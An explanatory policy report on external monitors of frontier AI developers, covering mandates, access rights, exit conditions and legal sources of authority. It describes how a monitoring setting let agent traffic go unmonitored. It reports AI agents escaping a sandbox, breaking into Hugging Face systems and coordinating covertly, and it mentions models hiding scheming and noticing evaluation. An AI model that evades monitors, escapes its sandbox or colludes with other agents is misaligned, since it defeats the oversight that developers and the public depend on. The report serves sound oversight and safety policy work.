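# Mandates, Access Rights and Exit Conditions for External Monitors of AI Developers

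## What is an external monitor of an AI developer?

An external monitor of an AI developer is an outside body that examines, over time, how a company builds, tests and uses its AI models. It looks at the company as well as the models, checking which systems the staff run, what safeguards surround them, and whether the company follows the practices it has described in public. The developers covered here are the few that build "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Two of them, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), gave outside examiners access to their internal systems in 2026. The most frequent examiner in these arrangements is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models and reviews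 companies' own risk assessments.

An embedded evaluator is an external monitor whose staff work within the developer, with access to its internal systems, employees and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard for this access at the level given to employees doing similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers (alignment is the work of making models pursue the aims their makers intend). Companies and journalists usually call this "employee-like" or "employee-level" access. The word "embedded" refers to where the evaluators work and what they can access, not how long they stay. Some of the embedded assessments of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, so they count as monitoring only in a limited sense.

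Nearly all of this practice dates from 2026. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, to see where it would fail. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In July, OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and in August NPR reported a similar case at Meta. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving embedded evaluators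 ongoing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. A week later METR published the results of a separate three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring (METR, *Updates*). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed this phase but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

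### Monitors, testers, auditors, regulators and software

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies has consisted of one-off model tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations conducted on frontier models. The evaluator typically sends prompts to the model and receives its output over the internet through an API. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version of it, its raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Such a test can measure what a model is able to do, but it does not directly show the tester whether employees have connected the same model to the servers on which they train its successor,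 or what happens when an alarm goes off there.

Reviewing a company's documents brings outsiders closer to the company but is still not monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers could judge whether the company's argument was coherent, but they could not check the safeguards it relied on.

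An internal audit team can see much more, and its members may know the systems better than any outsider will. But the company hires them and decides what becomes public. Brundage and colleagues call this companies "grading their own homework" and note that it has a mixed record in other industries. Amodei has conceded that in Anthropic's published reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Bringing in outsiders does not entirely remove the problem, because for now the developers choose them too, a worry that experts raised in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

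A regulator has public authority and, depending on the law, can demand records, order changes and impose penalties across a whole industry. A private monitor under a voluntary agreement has only the powers the agreement grants, mainly to observe and report. One body can hold both roles. For example, bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees are both government officials and embedded monitors. Amodei cites them as a precedent, and Charnock and colleagues also cite on-site inspection in nuclear power and meat production.

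Engineers also use the word "monitor" for software that checks the activity of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In agent monitoring, the developer runs automated checks, often other AI models, to catch misbehaviour, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. An external monitor may examine this system, as METR did at Anthropic in March when it checked how much agent traffic the software covered and how easily an agent could fool it.

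Brundage and colleagues prefer the term "frontier AI auditing", by which they mean third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor who does this repeatedly for the same developer is an external monitor. Repetition matters because developers retrain models, give agents new tools and rewrite the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it may mislead within days or weeks.

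### What outsiders cannot see

A frontier developer has models that nobody outside the company can use. Some are awaiting release and others will never be released, but employees may already use them to write code, run experiments and train or evaluate other models. This internal use has its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. Outsiders who test models only after release would have been too late to observe these failures.

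Training runs produce records that the finished model does not reveal, including checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intermediate stages), the training tasks, and the scoring rules used to reward the model. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model as an example. During one stretch of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. They also warn that signs of scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can grow during training and then become hidden if the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocuously. Someone who receives only the final model could miss these changes entirely.

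There are also logs of agents' work, which record their commands, their messages, the alerts they set off and how staff responded. The volume can be hard to manage. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Logs are also hard to interpret without knowing how the company has connected its systems. One flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March depended on a single software setting, and METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure.

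The company's safety staff and their papers make up the rest. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives examples of such data: in-house tests of a model's ability to do AI research, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how employees used the models. Staff also know things that are never written down. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site reviewers more in casual conversation than through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with management.

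There are real reasons not to close the gap by publishing everything. Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The monitor therefore works as a go-between, reviewing information the public cannot see and publishing conclusions the public can use. But readers often have to take those conclusions on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states the evaluators' highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. How far readers should trust such a monitor depends largely on the terms under which it works.

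### Mandate, access and exit

The mandate, access rights and exit conditions largely determine how an external monitor works. The mandate is the document or law that sets the monitor's questions, powers, duties, reporting lines and duration. Access rights cover what the monitor may see, test, copy and ask, and whom it may speak to. An exit condition is a rule, fixed in advance, for when and how the arrangement ends or pauses. Negotiators could draft these terms separately, but a fault in one tends to undermine the others, as an invented case shows.

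A developer invites a monitor to judge the company's "internal safety". The monitor can read policy documents and interview staff, but it cannot open the chat system that employees use all day. The company can dismiss the monitor at any time, without notice or explanation.

In the second month, an engineer mentions in the company chat that agents on one computing cluster have been running for weeks with agent monitoring switched off. According to the policy documents, monitoring covers every agent. The external monitor reads the documents, interviews the people the company suggests, and finds no gap. It asks for the chat logs as a cross-check, and the company replies that they have no bearing on internal safety. Nobody defined "internal safety" in writing, so the monitor cannot show that the company is wrong. It could complain in public, but the company might end its access that same afternoon,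 so the monitor's director decides to wait for a clearer case.

Fixing any one fault alone would not help much. If the mandate were to determine whether agent monitoring covers every agent that can reach the training servers, the monitor could explain exactly why it needs the chat logs, but the company could still dismiss it for asking. If the company only opened the chat system, the monitor would find the engineer's message, but the company would reply that the cluster belongs to a research team and lies outside the task. With the mandate still vague and the chat system still closed, a guarantee of three months' notice would only give the monitor longer to look in the wrong places. The monitor could also never finish its work under the vague mandate, because no particular finding would settle whether the company was "safe".

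Parts of this invented case resemble real events. When OpenAI announced its November agreements, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack, its staff chat system, and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list, that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's assessors also have narrower questions than the monitor in the invented case, and a narrow question can require less access. Apollo Research, for instance, is to assess four stated claims. One of them, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their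 developers' intentions, can largely be assessed from training data and checkpoints. Another, that models have not attempted such subversion during internal use, looks harder to settle without hearing what employees noticed and told each other.

### Three ways an arrangement ends

The reasons for a monitor's exit can differ so much that a single rule for all exits would work badly. Whatever the reason, outsiders see only that the monitor's staff have stopped coming to the office.

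Withdrawal is the monitor's own decision to stop because it can no longer do its task credibly. The developer may have refused it access to a system it needs to examine to answer the central question, or insisted on changes to its findings. A monitor that stays on in such conditions puts its name to a conclusion it cannot support. But if it leaves, the company has one fewer outsider watching it, and confidentiality terms will usually limit what the monitor can say about why it left.

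Termination is the developer's decision to end access. Sometimes the developer will have good grounds, because evaluators with deep access are a security risk. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend procedures for revoking access quickly. They also mention a more troubling option, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. They offer it as a way to manage reputational and legal risk and to attract hesitant companies, and it might work. But they also hold that a developer should not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that principle seems hard to uphold if the developer can read the draft and then cancel the assessment.

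Completion means that the monitor has done what the mandate asked. An investigation of a single incident has a natural end, even if the date moves. The Hugging Face inquiry, for example, grew from two planned days on site to six. A fixed term, by contrast, can run out before the work is done. Apollo Research's team of six is to work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which are to list the questions it could not assess. Ongoing monitoring, which Amodei promised and Charnock and colleagues recommend, has no natural end, so it needs a completion condition, a test that shows when the task is finished or can shrink. Without one, the monitoring will continue until one side no longer wants it.

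A developer has some reason to let these categories blur. If it doesn't want to be seen dismissing its monitor, it could let the contract lapse and call the work complete. Or it could keep the contract in force but narrow the monitor's access, answering requests late and moving helpful employees to other jobs, until the monitor gives up. Access depends on particular people. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, and the company later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. Nothing in the public account ties the dismissals to the evaluators' work, but a monitor can lose its most helpful contact at a company without any change to its agreement. If the monitor then leaves, the paperwork will record a withdrawal, even though the developer caused it. Rules that protect the monitor only against formal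 dismissal would not cover this case.

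## Who can give a monitor its authority?

Suppose the company in the invented case refuses a second time to give the monitor its chat logs. The consequences depend mostly on who gave the monitor its authority. A monitor working under a private contract can argue, complain in public or leave. If a regulator or judge backs the request, a refusal may lead to a fine or a court hearing.

The table compares six possible sources of authority. The Illinois and European rows describe enacted law. The last row describes a proposal, since no treaty gives inspectors access to AI developers today.

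| Source of authority | Who appoints the monitor | Who can compel access | Who can dismiss the monitor | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | The developer | Nobody, beyond what the contract grants | The developer, on the contract's terms | The monitor protests, publishes or withdraws |
| Industry accord | Each company that signed | Nobody | The company | Bad publicity and political pressure |
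| Statute (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer, within the law's tests of independence and competence | The state, through penalties | The developer, which must still have an audit every year | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Regulator's power (EU) | The European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
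| Court order or settlement | A judge, or the parties with official approval | The judge | The judge, or the authority that made the settlement | Contempt of court, or a revived prosecution |
| International agreement (proposed) | An international body | The host government, if it honours the treaty | The international body, though a host government could expel inspectors | A complaint to the member states, and perhaps sanctions |

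These sources of authority overlap in practice. A statute may require a developer to sign a contract with an auditor, or a developer may sign one to keep a political promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked its November agreements with four evaluators to its commitments under the White House accord.

### Contracts and testing by consent

A contract can give a monitor deeper access than any American statute now does, and the work can start within weeks. But the developer picks the monitor, decides whether to renew the contract, and may supply the tools. The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used the credits to read the agents' logs with a model from the same family as the agents. They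 would have had no legal means of compelling OpenAI to provide the credits if it had refused.

Government testers can also depend on developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, which give it substantial access for a public body. NIST, the federal standards agency, reports more than 40 completed CAISI evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards.

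President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept to the same principle. Developers may give the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The final order, as quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews and would share it only with a select group of companies. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government's testers may see, or whether a company that refuses them faces any consequences.

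### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company commits to maintaining internal controls over its models' capabilities and alignment, and to empowering an internal team to make sure the controls work. Each also commits to having an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

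The outside assessor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company sets those intentions, so a developer could pass with weak controls that ran as designed. The assessor reports to the board committee, and none of the four undertakings names a reader outside the company or specifies who is qualified to do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies the question of who audits the auditors as a loophole. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it.

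The accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the published undertakings only commit the companies to meet and agree on standards and best practices, and do not let one company inspect another.

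The accord had no dates for two months, until the six companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on some. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, which is a weaker promise than the others.

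Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At the end of the month it should be fairly easy to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to see what that auditor may access or whether the company could dismiss them in February.

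The accord's main sanction is political. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify" the steps into law later, so a company that ignored them would give legislators a reason to act.

### Illinois: a compulsory yearly audit

Illinois was the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

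From then on, each large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on "frontier AI frameworks", the published documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these risks include a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Skadden describes the audit's scope more broadly, as compliance with the Act's obligations. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given the power to carry out the framework, and recommends improvements.

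Under the Illinois requirements described in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer must give the auditor reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, subject to reasonable security rules. No contract guarantees this access. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

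This might get the chat logs for the monitor in the invented case, if the monitor could show that the logs bear on whether the company followed its framework. The argument would be strong if the framework promised agent monitoring on every cluster. But developers write their own frameworks, and a vaguer one would give the auditor less to hold the company to.

The state sees less than the auditor. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it sends the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to see it. An official who suspected that a redaction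 hid a bad finding would have to look for another legal way to get the original.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A developer that defied its auditor might worry more about a public record of breaking the law.

### California: rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. They regulate the people who do the auditing and leave developers almost untouched.

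SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to draw up the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The text sets no date by which the agency must designate any IVO, although some press accounts gave January 2028 as the deadline for certifying the first organisations.

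An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the IVO can reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The state can suspend an IVO from its list on grounds that include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation in an audit report, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. But the law gives the IVO no right of access, does not stop a developer from removing even a good auditor from its offices, and explicitly leaves developers free not to engage an IVO at all.

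Developers have one incentive to get an audit under a standard identified through the law. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer that expects lawsuits may find the audit worth paying for.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's current work inside developers looks more like research than a compliance check, and could fall outside that definition.

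The independence rules bar an auditor from reviewing its own work and from assigning anyone who, as an employee of the company in the preceding 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. They may do so as soon as the audit ends, because legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have barred such jobs for another year. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, after written notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation.

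AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access either, but it makes a refusal harder to hide. The auditor's report must list any matters in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access it had. If a company withheld its chat logs from a covered audit that needed them, the auditor would have to record the gap in the report. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

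Other states have gone less far. Connecticut has a pilot programme that can select up to five IVOs, Virginia is studying whether the idea is feasible, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

### The FRONTIER Act bill

In July 2026 representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would require large frontier developers to have IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department verify every six months that they are mitigating catastrophic risks. That is twice as often as in Illinois. The bill would also combine compulsory audits, which Illinois has without a state licence for auditors, with government approval of auditors, which California has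 in the form of a state designation but without compulsory audits.

The bill would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers over third-party auditing, risk transparency or incident reporting. The override seems very likely to cover the Illinois audit requirement. Congress could therefore replace an existing requirement with a stronger one, or with a weaker one if negotiators weakened the bill's audit and kept the override.

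MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that the bill had not advanced, and at the end of that month Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest power of access now in law. Under Article 92 of the 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model through its AI Office or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission may do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, or to judge compliance when the documents a developer has supplied are not enough. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline,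 and the fines for failing to comply. These rules also cover American developers that offer their models in Europe.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer has no say in whether the experts keep their appointment.

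A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established on 1 June 2026, can issue a "qualified alert" when a model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert can lead the Commission to investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, The Next Web reported.

The scope of access in practice depends on implementing rules. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the Commission's March 2026 draft of these rules. Access would cover source code, model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It would also include the power to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it. The draft sets independence criteria for the experts and gives developers at least 14 days to respond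 to preliminary findings. The final rules may differ.

The power to modify the system can affect whether a test is fair. Developers normally log the prompts sent to their models. A company could use those logs to work out what the Commission's experts were testing and adjust the model before they had finished. Experts could prevent this by disabling the logs, but the developer would then have no record of what outsiders had done with its most valuable asset. Some neutral record would probably have to replace the logs.

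Article 92 authorises an evaluation of a particular model, which ends when the Commission has its answer, so it does not create an embedded evaluator. Because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, the Act may not cover a model that staff use only internally.

### Courts and treaties

Courts can impose a monitor on a company that does not want one. In a monitorship, a judge orders the oversight, or the company accepts it to settle a case with a regulator or prosecutor. The company usually pays the monitor and may propose candidates, but it cannot end the arrangement by itself. If it refuses the monitor access, it may face contempt proceedings or the original charges again.

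A settlement in either of two lawsuits against OpenAI could include a monitor. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Duball noted that a class action over the same break-in alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law. But a settlement would bind only one company, and only after something had gone wrong. Its terms would probably also follow the claims in the lawsuit, which might not match the risks that most worry safety researchers.

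Inspection under an international agreement would reach further than national laws, which bind only developers that operate or sell in the country. Neither the United States nor China, for example, can use its own laws to send monitors into laboratories in the other country. If two governments agreed to limit some kind of training, each would want to know whether the other's companies were complying, and neither would trust the other's word or an auditor the other had chosen. Inspectors who answered to a joint body could supply evidence that both sides accepted.

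The drawback is that treaty inspectors have no police and depend on the host government to let them in, as UN weapons inspectors in Iraq repeatedly found. Governments would also hesitate to let foreign nationals near model weights that they regard as a security asset. An agreement might have to begin with something less sensitive, such as how much computing power a site uses. Such an agreement would at first be a poor substitute for an embedded evaluator, and it would take years to negotiate.

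### Should mandates be voluntary or legal?

The Trump administration is the most powerful defender of voluntary mandates. Eastland reported that the administration has held that AI companies are responsible for policing themselves. Trump has argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" in a post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Sacks has also dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", an objection that would apply to voluntary assessments too.

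The clearest advantage of a voluntary mandate is speed. About a month after Anthropic promised embedded access, a METR team had begun to receive it. In Illinois, the audit duty will start almost eighteen months after the governor's signature, and California does not have to open its registry until 2029. By then, developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

Voluntary arrangements also leave more room to experiment. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group, called a state framework for IVOs premature. David London, who runs its work with state governments, argued in MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of adding a separate regime. The state of the science gives this argument some support. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both evaluators and AI companies said that current methods are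 far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted there, said that widening an evaluation from one model to a system of many agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, developers could be passing bad tests for years.

SB 813 partly answers this objection, because each IVO proposes its own methods and the agency must keep revising its criteria as technology and standards change. Amendments in August also removed a planned state commission and state-set safety standards. BSA welcomed those changes but still opposed the bill. The objection is stronger against fixed tests than against a duty to give a competent outsider access.

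The argument from trust is harder to check. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to confide in on-site reviewers, but staff may be more guarded with someone who reports to an attorney general. Some of the current work is also openly collaborative. Goodfire, for instance, is to help debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A government inspector is hard to imagine in that role. But a company can admit a legally required auditor and still invite collaborators, so the argument supports continuing voluntary work more than it supports avoiding legislation.

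Those who want legal mandates are concerned that developers can otherwise refuse to be monitored. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations that promote independent evaluation, write that the practice now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely control what is evaluated, who evaluates it, who pays and what becomes public. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, welcomed the June executive order but said that voluntary frameworks are not enough. He wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous systems, a power well beyond that of a monitor. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms.

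The race matters because a developer that admits evaluators gives up staff time, takes on a security risk and may have to delay a release, while a rival that keeps them out avoids all this. An accord spreads the burden only among developers that sign and comply, whereas a statute can also bind the rest. This probably helps explain why some developers favour legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California bills. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, offered a different reason in the Daily Herald, comparing AI to cars, electricity and air travel and arguing that the public came to trust these because governments built safeguards around them.

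The legal side has the better argument about whether companies should be able to refuse a monitor. A monitor that the company can dismiss is least secure when it has found something serious, even if the company welcomed it at first. The strongest opposing arguments concern timing and method, and they should weaken as evaluators gain experience. But the companies' support for legislation proves less than it seems to, because the laws they backed require so little of them. In Illinois the developer still chooses its auditor and redacts the report before the state reads it, and in California it need not hire an auditor at all. Kalkar and colleagues themselves warn that a mandate without sound institutional design can leave oversight open to capture by the industry.

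A harder test of that support would be a law that required a developer to give a regulator its reasons for dismissing its monitor and let the regulator read the unredacted findings. The contract could still settle practical details, such as which systems the monitor may access and how it handles secrets. Neither California act has such a rule. The White House accord covers more of the leading American developers than any evaluator programme, but it leaves the matter to each company.

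## What should a mandate settle before work begins?

Every external monitor needs a written mandate that states what it is there to do. Under today's voluntary arrangements, the evaluator and the developer set the mandate in an agreement that outsiders seldom see in full. Compulsory audits need a written mandate too, because a statute like the Illinois act sets the subject of the audit but leaves most of the working detail to the auditor and the developer.

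The parties have to agree on the question and on what would count as an answer. They must decide which systems the monitor may examine and when, who reads the report, and what happens if the developer ignores it. The terms on money, staffing and legal liability may have the most influence on whether a monitor is free to be critical, even though they look like administrative details.

### The question and the standard of judgment

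Suppose a mandate reads: "The monitor will assess whether the company's internal safety practices are adequate." Like "internal safety" in the invented case, "adequate" has no definition here, so nobody can say how large a gap would matter. A testable version has to pick one safeguard and say how it could fail:

> By 31 March, the monitor will determine whether agent monitoring covered at least 99% of the sessions that AI agents ran on the training cluster in January and February, and whether staff reviewed every high-severity alert within 24 hours. The monitor will draw a random sample of sessions from the cluster's own access logs.

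The last sentence matters as much as the numbers, because a monitor that sampled from the monitoring system's records would see only monitored sessions and measure coverage as 100%. The software setting behind METR's March finding at Anthropic left traffic out of monitoring in this way. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing the setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, and the monitoring software then ignored that traffic entirely.

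The standard also determines how much work the monitor has to do. If 1% of sessions escape monitoring, a random sample of 299 will miss all of them about one time in twenty, so a sample of roughly 300 with no unmonitored sessions lets the monitor say with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. Showing 99.9% coverage with the same confidence would take about 3,000 sessions. Random sampling suits accidental gaps, but an agent that evades monitoring on purpose might do so in only one session out of a hundred thousand. To test for that, the monitor would have to act as the misbehaving agent and try to evade monitoring.

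Someone still has to choose the 99% figure, and a developer that does so alone can pick one it already meets. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a standards body set minimum requirements for evaluations, and that evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, which will happen often. For example, nobody can yet put a defensible percentage on whether a model is aligned. In such cases, the mandate can at least require the monitor to say how confident it is and what evidence would change its mind.

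### Verifying claims or looking for unknown problems

Under the rewritten sentence, the monitor checks something the company might already have said about itself. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, proposes this approach for embedded work in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with evaluators verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, had earlier described third-party assessments in similar terms, but as a way to "confirm" evaluations or claims, in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). A mandate should use Apollo's verbs, "verify" and "falsify", since a monitor whose task is to confirm a claim has no obvious way to report that it is false.

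Claims make a mandate manageable because both sides can see which evidence bears on each claim and can tell when the work is finished. But a developer writes its own claims, and the worst problems may be ones nobody thought to make a claim about. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and coordinated an attack over several days. A company that had thought to promise its agents would not do this would probably have taken steps to stop them.

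METR's new mandate at OpenAI is closer to an open search. Under the terms thezvi quotes, METR will set its own priorities and revise its searches as it looks for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. But it may search only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using access and resources that the two have agreed on. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as an embedded evaluator's main function.

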